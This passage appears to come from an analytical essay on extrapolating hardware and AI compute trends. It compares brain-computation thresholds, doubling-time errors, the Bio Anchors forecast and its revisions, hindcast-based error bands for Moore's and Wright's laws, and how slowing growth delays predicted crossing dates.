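Operations per second may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate, and these estimates use the word "operation" in different ways. Moravec counted computer instructions and Bostrom counted bits. Carlsmith thought 8-bit arithmetic would probably be precise enough, whereas *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* counts double-precision (64-bit) operations. A forecaster who takes the threshold from one source and computer speeds from another may be comparing different quantities.

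A computer also needs memory for the strength of every synapse. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes. This matched his estimate of the speed required, 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so he expected them to have enough speed and enough memory at about the same time. Bostrom thought speed would be the harder requirement to meet, because a synapse that stores a byte and receives 100 signals a second needs far more processing than storage.

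Bostrom's argument fails at the lower firing rate. If a synapse receives at most one signal a second, and each signal takes one operation, a simulation needs at most one operation per second for each byte of memory. A computer with the usual ratio of memory to speed would therefore run out of memory no later than it ran out of speed. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in his brain simulation and had to regenerate them at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues now identify memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains.

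Those links matter because a processor waiting for data does nothing useful, however fast it is. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the group therefore measured the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a network along which a computer can pass information each second. It estimated 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ for the brain. Its cost figures for 2015, which spread the price of the hardware over five years of use, show how much depends on the measure:

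| What the hardware must match | Estimate for the brain | Cost per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s | $2 to $700 billion |
| Communication | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | $4,700 to $170,000 |
| Storage | 10 to 100 terabytes | 0.7 to 7 cents |

By storage, then, a brain's worth of hardware was already cheaper than any worker in 2015. By communication it was far too expensive for ordinary work, and AI Impacts expected the cost to fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. By operations, the answer could be almost anything. (The storage figure is for disks, which are much too slow to hold the synapses of a running simulation.)

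The range for communication spans a factor of 36 instead of hundreds of billions because it leaves out the most uncertain quantity, the work a neuron does when a signal arrives. The range is the group's estimate of the number of synapses, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, multiplied by its estimate of the firing rate, 0.1 to 2 per second. If the work done by each neuron is large, a computer with enough communication could still be too slow.

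Experiments have not settled how much of that work a computer must copy, even for very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models now reproduce some particular behaviours, and propose collecting structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which biological details a faithful simulation needs.

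## Why errors in the growth rate matter more

A forecaster who uses Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power may have the threshold wrong by a factor of a hundred, which adds or removes 6.64 doublings. A mistake about the doubling time affects every doubling until the threshold is reached, so the further away the threshold is, the larger the error in the predicted date.

### Comparing the two errors

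Call the number of doublings still needed N, and let k again be the factor by which the threshold is too low. Then:

delay from a wrong doubling time = error in the doubling time × N

delay from a wrong threshold = doubling time × log2(k)

Bostrom's upper threshold was 16 doublings away. Reaching it would take 16 years if computing power doubled every 12 months and 24 years if it doubled every 18 months. At the faster rate, an error in the brain estimate would add the same eight years only if it had made the threshold 256 times too low.

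For nearby thresholds, a hundredfold error in the threshold matters more than a 50 percent error in the doubling time. If the true doubling time is 50 percent longer than the forecaster assumed, a threshold N doublings away takes 50 percent longer to reach, which is the same delay as adding N ÷ 2 doublings at the assumed rate. A hundredfold error in the threshold adds 6.64 doublings. The two delays are equal when N is 13.3, which means the threshold is 10,000 times the present level. Bostrom's lower threshold was only six doublings away, so the choice between his two rates moved the date by three years, while a hundredfold error in the threshold would have moved it by at least 6.6 years.

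A forecaster can also make both mistakes. With a threshold a hundred times higher and a doubling every 18 months, Bostrom's 16 years become 34. On their own, the slower rate adds eight years and the higher threshold adds 6.6. The remaining 3.3 years are added because the extra doublings also happen at the slower rate.

### Tuomi and Kurzweil on Moore's law

Tuomi made the same point with transistors. Over the four decades for which people often say Moore's law held, a doubling every year gives 40 doublings and a doubling every three years gives about 13. A chip on the faster path would end up with about 100 million times as many transistors as one on the slower path. Uncertainty about the doubling time was a practical problem, because the semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but used a doubling time of three years in its near-term forecasts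 for microprocessors.

If an estimate of the physical limits of chips is off by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the predicted date when manufacturers reach those limits shifts by 3.3 years at the faster of Tuomi's two rates and by ten years at the slower. Tuomi underestimated this shift when he wrote that an order-of-magnitude error would create "at most a few months of error" in the date.

Kurzweil replied in 2003 that the exact wording of Moore's law mattered little, because many separate measures of information technology had grown exponentially. He also argued that Moore had only corrected an early error when he changed the doubling time from one year to two. But Mollick quotes Moore's 1975 prediction that "the new slope might approximate a doubling every two years", which suggests Moore was describing a change in the trend.

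Tuomi's own data fit Kurzweil's main point that transistor counts grew close to exponentially from 1971 to 2000, but a forecaster who used the popular 18-month version of Moore's law would still have been badly wrong about dates. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months. In 1971, Moore's two-year rule would have predicted the date of a 42-million-transistor processor to within a year. Doubling every 18 months would have given a date almost eight years too early, and yearly doubling would have given 1985.

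### Choosing the years and the measure

The doubling time varied widely around the 24.5-month average. Tuomi fitted separate trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found that the counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared in the 1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. A thousandfold increase takes 18 years at the first rate and 45 years at the last.

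Transistor counts then jumped because Intel began putting more memory on the processor chip. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and a new version a couple of months later had 19 million because of the added memory. A forecaster who extrapolated from the late 1990s would have had to decide whether to include the memory transistors.

Processor speed grew at yet another rate. In the decade when transistor counts doubled every 22 months, the number of instructions Intel's processors could carry out per second took more than three years to double.

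Prices are even harder to measure, because a computer sold today does more than one sold five years ago at the same price. Economists estimate what the added speed and memory are worth and subtract that value from the price. Tuomi collected several such estimates and converted them to halving times, but he mistakenly treated a 41 percent fall in price as if it let a dollar buy 41 percent more. The buyer pays 59 cents for what used to cost a dollar, so a dollar buys 69 percent more. The last column below gives the corrected halving times.

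| Desktop and personal computer prices | Yearly fall | Halving time according to Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18 percent | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1989–1994 | 34 percent | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994–1999 | 41 percent | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17 percent | 53 months | 45 months |

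The correction weakens Tuomi's conclusion that the evidence did not show computing costs halving every 18 months, because Berndt and colleagues estimated a faster fall for the late 1990s. If anything, it strengthens his broader point. The last two rows describe personal computers over nearly the same years, but one halving time is almost three times the other. A thousandfold fall in price would take 13 years at one rate and 37 at the other.

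### Moravec's two dates

Bostrom, like Moravec, noticed in the late 1990s that the doubling time had shortened from 24 months to about 12. The faster growth visibly affected Moravec's forecasts. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second. He wrote that if the current rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, summarises the book as predicting human-level AI in 2010. Moravec gave that date for the supercomputer, in a conditional statement about hardware.

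By 1998 Moravec had raised the requirement tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, yet he now expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Suppose that $1,000 bought 1,000 MIPS in 1998, which is the general-purpose speed he gave for Deep Blue. The brain was then 16.6 doublings away:

| Doubling time | 10 million MIPS (1988 estimate) | 100 million MIPS (1998 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2025 | 2031 |
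| 18 months | 2018 | 2023 |
| 12 months | 2011 | 2015 |

Raising the brain estimate tenfold delays the date by three to seven years. Replacing the oldest doubling time with the newest brings the date forward by 16 years on the higher estimate, so the combined effect of the two changes is an earlier date.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, of when developers would be able to afford the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train.

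Cotra estimated the requirement from several biological comparisons. One started from the computing a human brain does, and another from all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. She combined the estimates into a weighted average. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives its median as 10³⁵ operations. Developers therefore needed twelve orders of magnitude more computing, or about 40 doublings.

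Three trends would help developers cross the threshold: growing budgets, cheaper computing, and algorithmic progress, which lets them reach the same result with less computing. Multiplying the three gives the growth of effective compute. Cotra's median date fell in the early 2050s. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) kept her approach and added a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research and so speed up the rest. This brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

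In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in these forecasts with data that Epoch AI had collected since, as Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was 10.7-fold. Over five years, the assumed rate gives an increase of about 600 times and the observed rate about 140,000 times, so the error in the growth rate made the forecast too low by a factor of 230.

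The forecast was close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive given how many data centres companies later built. It did not account for companies making their training runs longer. But most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which the forecast put at 30 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 200 percent.

Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computing than AlexNet. The computing required had halved roughly every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year.

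Cotra then lowered this rate. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could work directly on the cost of training a transformative model, because no such model existed. The argument was sensible, but the rate should have been adjusted upward. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

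The waiting-time formula shows roughly how much each mistake was worth:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Twelve orders of magnitude take | A hundredfold threshold error costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (assumed) | 21.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 4.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted) | 18.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 8.3-fold (only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13.1 years | 2.2 years |
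| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 11.7 years | 1.9 years |

Cotra's downward adjustment alone accounted for 3.6 years of error, as much as getting the threshold wrong by a factor of 100. The full error in the growth rate made the forecast wrong by ten years. At the assumed rate, the threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to produce the same error.

This simplifies Cotra's model, in which she used a wide range of possible requirements and did not assume that budgets would grow at the same pace forever. Her median was therefore in the 2050s rather than about 2042, which is 21.6 years after 2020.

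The extrapolation gave a date that was too late. By early 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts of human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 in 2022. Her original forecast was worse because she allowed for slower progress than her source had measured, even though people who distrust exponential forecasts usually worry that growth will slow down.

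### How much of the correction was the growth rate

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rate explains only part of that result, because Crox also lowered the threshold. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and from that he calculated how much more effective compute full automation would take. This reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, a factor of 5,000.

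Crox's version of the original model predicted full automation of the economy in 2040. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, and the lower threshold alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after considering slower and faster scenarios. The threshold therefore moved the date slightly more than the growth rates did. A factor of 5,000 is more than twelve doublings, so an error of that size in the threshold still matters, even though the date depends on the threshold's logarithm.

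### The rate is still uncertain

Forecasters now have far more data on algorithmic progress than Cotra had, but estimates of its rate still vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the computing needed for a given result halves every 6, 7½ or 8 months. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys more estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

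If physical computing for training grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Crox's comparison, that interval has large consequences:

| Software progress per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow by twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.2-fold | 14.0 years |
| 3-fold | 10.8-fold | 11.6 years |
| 10-fold | 36-fold | 7.7 years |
| 50-fold | 180-fold | 5.3 years |

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and partly because the estimates depend on statistical assumptions. An earlier paper by the survey's author assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. A critic showed that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

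It may also be wrong to treat software and computing as separate trends. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements work like this, part of what researchers measure as software progress comes from training bigger models, and it would slow if growth in training compute slowed. An error in forecasting training compute would then also cause an error in forecasting software progress.

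### What Bio Anchors says about the method

Alexander counts the episode in favor of forecasting. Cotra predicted that progress in AI would come mainly from more computing and be smooth enough to measure, and she was right. Her model needed better numbers for one or two inputs, and a better number for algorithmic progress alone would have brought it close to current forecasts. The stranger biological comparisons don't trouble him either, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

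Agreement with the forecasts of 2026 only weakly supports the model. Epoch AI's data confirm how fast effective compute grew, but not that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations, and Crox arrived at 2030 by using a much lower figure.

Critics have argued that the method is unsound because it has so many adjustable inputs that a forecaster can reach almost any date, and may keep adjusting them until the date seems reasonable. On this view, a better figure for algorithmic progress would not have helped, because Cotra would have offset it by changing another input. Nobody can test that claim. Cotra did use her judgement to lower the rate of algorithmic progress, but she said so openly and expected many readers to change the number. Most of the error in that rate came from her main source, which had measured progress on an easier task.

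Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who rejected the comparison with brains, had another reason to expect an earlier date. He argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander grants that this reasoning led to the right conclusion, but he thinks existing methods just improved faster than Cotra expected. Some critics reply that a new method did arrive in 2024, when companies began getting better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander considers that change too small to explain an error of twenty years.

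Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified a more specific fault in 2022. Cotra had entered the halving time of computing prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values rather than ranges. She allowed for much uncertainty about the threshold, where the logarithm shrinks errors, but almost none about the growth rates, which affect every doubling. As a result, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. If she had let algorithmic progress vary between 30 and 200 percent a year, the time to cross twelve orders of magnitude would have ranged from 13 to 22 years, even without any uncertainty about the brain.

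## How far a good fit to past data can be trusted

Cotra entered her growth rates as single numbers, and most forecasters who extend a trend do the same. They usually justify the number with a chart on which decades of data lie close to a straight line. The slope of that line needs a margin of error even when the fit is close. Researchers have worked out how large the margin should be by making thousands of forecasts from old records and checking them against data from later years.

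### Why a straight line persuades

Past data can seem to fit an exponential trend closely partly because the chart uses a logarithmic scale. On a chart 15 centimetres tall that covers ten orders of magnitude, a computer with half the speed the trend predicts sits less than half a centimetre below the line, and one with a tenth of the predicted speed sits 1.5 centimetres below it. If speed doubles every 18 months, those gaps are delays of 18 months and five years. The scale suits judging dates, because equal distances stand for equal delays, but people compare the gap with the height of the chart, which depends on how much history the forecaster plots. Including another fifty years of slower machines makes the same five-year error look smaller.

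Forecasters also seldom show the trends that failed. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace." Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, checks this against several computer components. For twenty years, makers of DRAM, a computer's main memory, doubled the capacity of a chip every 18 months on average. After 1998 the doubling time was two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. Hard-drive prices fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a while and levelled off. Rieber acknowledges that computing per dollar, the measure Kurzweil usually emphasised, kept growing exponentially throughout, but anyone choosing a chart afterwards would choose that one because its trend had held.

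Energy offers a cleaner comparison, because two promising technologies started at almost the same time. Commercial nuclear power dates from 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use two years later, on a satellite. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare their prices. In 2013 dollars, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive, so a collection of exponential trends would include solar power but omit nuclear.

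Even a trend that did continue may fit several curves. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted four curves to six records of progress in storage, transmission and computing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Constant exponential growth lost in all six. Doubling times had become shorter, as Moravec had noticed in his own chart. Three faster curves fitted too closely to rank:

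- two exponential trends joined at a break
- Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date

The curves are close together in the years with data but "diverge wildly" afterwards, in the paper's words. The hyperbola must fail eventually because no machine can be infinitely fast, but its fit to past data doesn't show when.

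In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for the falling costs of 62 technologies. One of them, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined a trend in time with a trend in production. It fitted the past data well, but its errors on later years were so large and erratic that the group dropped it from the comparison. Because it had an extra term to adjust, the formula could fit chance variations in the past data that had no bearing on later costs.

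### Passing noise and lasting shocks

How far a trend can drift from its line depends on what happens after an unusual year. The ordinary way to fit a line treats every departure as passing noise around a fixed trend:

log(cost in year t) = starting level + yearly change × t + noise in year t

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

log(cost in year t) = log(cost in year t − 1) + yearly change + shock in year t

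Suppose a flood leaves hard drives 20 percent more expensive than the trend predicted. A forecaster who assumes a fixed trend expects the price to return to the trend line next year. If the forecaster instead assumes a random walk, the price is expected to fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level, so the 20 percent gap remains. Shocks accumulate under this second assumption, and over decades the price can move far from the original line.

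The random walk also gives a formula for the size of the error. Call the typical yearly shock K, measured in natural logarithms, the number of years ahead h, and the number of yearly changes in the record m. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Over h years, h new shocks arrive, and since the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute K² × h. The forecaster has also estimated the yearly change by averaging m past changes, each with its own shock, so the estimate has a variance of K² ÷ m. The forecast uses that estimate h times over, which multiplies its variance by h². Adding the two parts and taking the square root gives:

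typical error in the logarithm of the level = K × √(h + h² ÷ m)

When the horizon is as long as the record, future shocks and the uncertain slope contribute equally. Beyond that, the slope contributes more. (Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same record, which widens the band by about 6 percent with twenty yearly changes and 41 percent with five.)

Random shocks with lasting effects can make the estimated slope of an exponential trend wrong while barely worsening its fit to past data. If a quantity doubles every 18 months for twenty years, with lasting random shocks of about 20 percent a year, a straight line fitted to its logarithm will typically account for about 99 percent of the variation, because the quantity has grown ten-thousandfold. But chance alone will typically make the slope about 10 percent too steep or too shallow, which shifts a thirty-year forecast by about three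 years.

### Testing the formula on old data

A hindcast is a forecast that uses only data from before a chosen past date and is tested against what happened next. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk. At each point in a technology's history, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous six years and extended it from the last cost for up to twenty years. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool errors from steady and erratic technologies.

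The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted, which makes a typical error about 40 percent larger. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock repeat the following year. They chose a carry-over of 63 percent to match the size of the errors, although direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 25 percent, so the agreement in size is partly a result of that choice. The agreement in how the errors grew with the horizon is more impressive, because a single adjustment had to work at twenty horizons.

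Forecast errors shrank as the researchers lengthened the record from four yearly changes to sixteen, about as expected if each technology's rate of progress is fairly stable. If rates changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecasts made many years ahead. Up to eleven years ahead, this difference could easily be chance, but beyond that there is some evidence of a real bias, though from fewer technologies.

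Some of the 53 series contain structural breaks, where the trend itself changes. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks but extended each trend straight through them, so the measured errors include the misses that breaks caused. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair answer to the general worry that any trend might break tomorrow, but it is less help when a particular trend has a known reason to break, as in 1975, when Moore could see that chip designers were running out of wasted space. A forecaster who knows such a reason should use it instead of the average record of other technologies.

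The choice of technologies also favours the method somewhat. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster working in the past would not have had. The error formula might well have worked for the removed series, since it does not require costs to fall at any particular rate. But without them, the hindcasts cannot show how often a trend that looks promising after six years fails to continue.

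### An error band for the crossing date

As with an error in the threshold, dividing by the growth rate turns this error into years:

error in the date = K × √(h + h² ÷ m) ÷ yearly growth in natural logarithms

Suppose that computing speed per dollar doubles every 18 months, which is growth of 0.46 a year in natural logarithms. The record covers 20 yearly changes, and the yearly shock is 0.2, so that in a typical year the quantity ends up about 20 percent above or below where it should be. For a threshold ten years away:

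0.2 × √(10 + 100 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.46 = 1.7 years

For a threshold thirty years away:

0.2 × √(30 + 900 ÷ 20) ÷ 0.46 = 3.7 years

These bands are standard deviations, so the date should fall within the band about two-thirds of the time, and within a band twice as wide about 95 percent of the time. The table compares them with the bands that other assumptions about the shocks would give.

| What happens to a shock of 0.2 | Ten years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
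|---|---|---|
| It passes, and the trend is fixed | ±0.5 years | ±0.8 years |
| It lasts | ±1.7 years | ±3.7 years |
| It lasts, and 63 percent of it repeats the next year | ±2.2 years | ±5.1 years |

A forecaster who fits an ordinary regression line would report the band in the top row. At thirty years, that band is less than a sixth as wide as the one that matches the hindcasts.

The band stretches further on the late side, because more shocks arrive the longer the wait. Dividing by the growth rate is a shortcut that makes the band look symmetrical. With lasting shocks that do not repeat, the 95 percent band for the thirty-year forecast runs from about 24 years to 39.

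A shock of 0.2 is also rather small for a technology that improves this fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their two fitted curves give 0.29 and 0.37 for a cost that halves every 18 months. The price of DRAM fell at about that rate and had a yearly shock of 0.38. A shock of that size would nearly double every band in the table. The date is therefore less certain under fast growth than the division implies.

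A short record also widens the uncertainty band. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, but its data cover only about three years. Extending that trend for ten years, with the same shock of 0.2, gives a standard deviation of 3.2 years, and about three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the slope.

The slope of a trend can change, as it did for DRAM capacity. In 1998 a forecaster had twenty years of doublings every 18 months, as in the example. Extending them to 2010 gives eight more doublings, but chip makers managed five, so capacity was an eighth of the forecast. With lasting shocks of 0.2, the 95 percent band for twelve years allows an error of only about sixfold. A shock of 0.38 would have made the band wide enough to cover the miss easily, but a forecaster would have estimated a small shock from a record that had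 kept so closely to schedule. A smoother record produces a narrower band, which leaves less room for a change in slope.

The band also covers only the movement of the trend, not any error in the threshold. For Carlsmith's range, that error is about ten years either way at this doubling time, which is more than the 95 percent band in the thirty-year example. The band does not allow for the possibility that computers reach the threshold and the expected ability does not follow. The thirty-year example also goes beyond the twenty-year horizon of the main hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they included longer forecasts, but few of their series are long enough for such forecasts.

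### Does cost depend on time or on production?

In this research, "Moore's law" refers to an exponential fall in any technology's cost over time. A rival rule, Wright's law, comes from the engineer Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft. Under this rule, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. People often explain this as learning by doing.

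Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts for their 62 technologies, with Moore's law close behind. The difference between the rules was about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. The comparison also somewhat favored Wright's law, because it predicts unit cost at a given level of production, and someone who wants a date has to forecast production as well.

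Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two rules might agree. Suppose that cumulative production grows as e^(gt) while cost falls as e^(−rt), where t is time and g and r are the yearly rates. Eliminating t gives:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−r ÷ g)

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. When production grows exponentially, this produces the same curve as a steady percentage fall over time. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They also found that the exponent for Wright's law was close to r ÷ g, the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which production grows, as Sahal's argument requires.

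Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law differ once production growth changes. Suppose that computing per dollar has doubled every 18 months while production grew at a steady rate, and that this rate then halves. Under Moore's law, computing per dollar still doubles every 18 months, so a threshold 20 doublings away takes 30 years to reach. Under Wright's law, it doubles every three years, and the same threshold takes 60 years. If yearly output stopped growing, each doubling of cumulative production would take twice as long as the one before. The database of Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with non-exponential production to show which rule is right. The two forecasts can therefore differ by 30 years even when the trend's statistical error is only a few years.

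Performance per dollar for AI chips has grown while the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months. Nobody can tell from those two trends alone how fast performance per dollar would grow if sales levelled off.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached the same conclusion with 51 products and the random-walk approach. When production grows at a constant rate, the two rules have the same forecast error. They can be told apart only if the growth rate varies a lot, and in most of the data it does not. Lafond and colleagues also explain that a tight correlation between cost and production proves little, because any two quantities that both change steadily for years will appear related. In about half the cases, the standard regression of cost on production failed a common check for this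 kind of false relationship.

Other evidence on the cause is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found technologies that improved substantially with hardly any production, which learning by doing does not easily explain. Causation can also run the other way, because lower prices attract more buyers and so raise production. A good test needs output that changes for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and two colleagues sought such a test in the Second World War, when military demand drove production.

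### The case for simple extrapolation

Extrapolation is still a reasonable way to forecast. The hindcasts used six years of data and no knowledge of chemistry, electronics or farming, yet their errors were predictable up to twenty years ahead. Experts do not always do as well. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Expert forecasts are also hard to evaluate because each involves different people and judgements, whereas anyone can test the same extrapolation method thousands of times and count how often it is wrong.

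Forecasters can use the measured errors to estimate probabilities as well as a single price. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of price changes and expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. A sceptic who thinks that chance is too low can propose a different value for the size of the yearly shocks or for how much of each shock carries over into the next year, which is more useful than arguing about whether trends last.

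Research has since moved from costs towards how new technologies spread. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, including forecasts based on time, production and the spread of technologies. In the same research group, Wagenvoort compiled 120 histories of technologies spreading for *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). He forecast the spread of newer technologies from the pattern these histories share, in which growth eventually levels off. Outcomes fall inside his stated ranges about as often as they should, but the ranges are wide. His median forecast for solar power in 2050 is roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year, about as much useful energy as the world consumes today, with a 90 percent interval from 13 to 470.

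## What happens to the date when growth slows

If growth slows before the threshold is reached, the crossing date comes later, and an error in the threshold shifts that date by more years than the delay formula gives. How many more depends on how growth slows. The quantity may level off at a ceiling, as in Wagenvoort's forecasts of solar power, or it may keep growing indefinitely, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

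### Growth towards a ceiling

A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out exponential and levels off. Its growth rate falls as it uses up the room below the ceiling: at 10 percent of the ceiling it still grows at 90 percent of its original rate, and at 90 percent of the ceiling it grows at only 10 percent of that rate. If "exponential level" means the level that the early trend would have reached by a given date, then:

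logistic level = ceiling ÷ (1 + ceiling ÷ exponential level)

Call the threshold's share of the ceiling f. Setting the logistic level equal to the threshold and solving gives:

exponential level = threshold ÷ (1 − f)

So when the logistic curve reaches the threshold, the exponential is already above it by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). Counting that factor in doublings gives the delay:

delay = initial doubling time × log2(1 ÷ (1 − f))

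| Threshold as a share of the ceiling | Delay in doublings | Delay if the first doublings take 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 | about a week |
| 10 percent | 0.15 | 3 months |
| 50 percent | 1 | 18 months |
| 90 percent | 3.3 | 5 years |
| 99 percent | 6.6 | 10 years |
| 100 percent | infinite | never reached |

Logistic and exponential curves are hard to tell apart in early data. At 10 percent of its ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10 percent below the exponential. The cost of a fast-improving technology commonly ends a year 20 percent or more away from its trend, so nobody could detect a gap that small. Yet with a doubling every 18 months, the exponential forecast rises a hundredfold over the next ten years, while the logistic forecast can never rise more than tenfold, because it starts at a tenth of its ceiling.

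Suppose a forecaster puts the threshold at 0.9 percent of the ceiling, and the true threshold is a hundred times higher, at 90 percent. The ordinary formula gives a delay of 6.64 doublings, or about 10 years. Because growth slows near the ceiling, the actual delay is longer by about 3.3 times the initial doubling time, which brings it to about 15 years. If the forecaster's estimate had been 2 percent of the ceiling, and the true threshold were again a hundred times higher, it would be twice the ceiling and the quantity would never reach it. The ordinary formula would still give a delay of about 10 years.

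### When each doubling takes longer

Growth can also slow without any ceiling. Suppose that the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes 10 percent longer than the last, so that q = 1.1 in this formula:

time for n doublings = first doubling time × (qⁿ − 1) ÷ (q − 1)

If the first doubling takes 1.5 years and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, six doublings take 11.6 years instead of the 9 expected at a constant rate. A forecaster might attribute that delay to a few bad years, but the seventh doubling takes 2.7 years and the thirteenth takes 4.7. If the threshold is a hundred times higher than the forecaster thought, the 6.64 doublings needed after the first six take about 23.5 years instead of 10.

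A hundredfold error now costs more for distant thresholds, such as the upper one in Bostrom's 1998 forecast, which was 16 doublings away:

| Doublings to the original threshold | Delay from a hundredfold error, constant doubling time | Same error, each doubling 10 percent longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 13 years |
| 6 | 10 years | 23.5 years |
| 16 | 10 years | 61 years |

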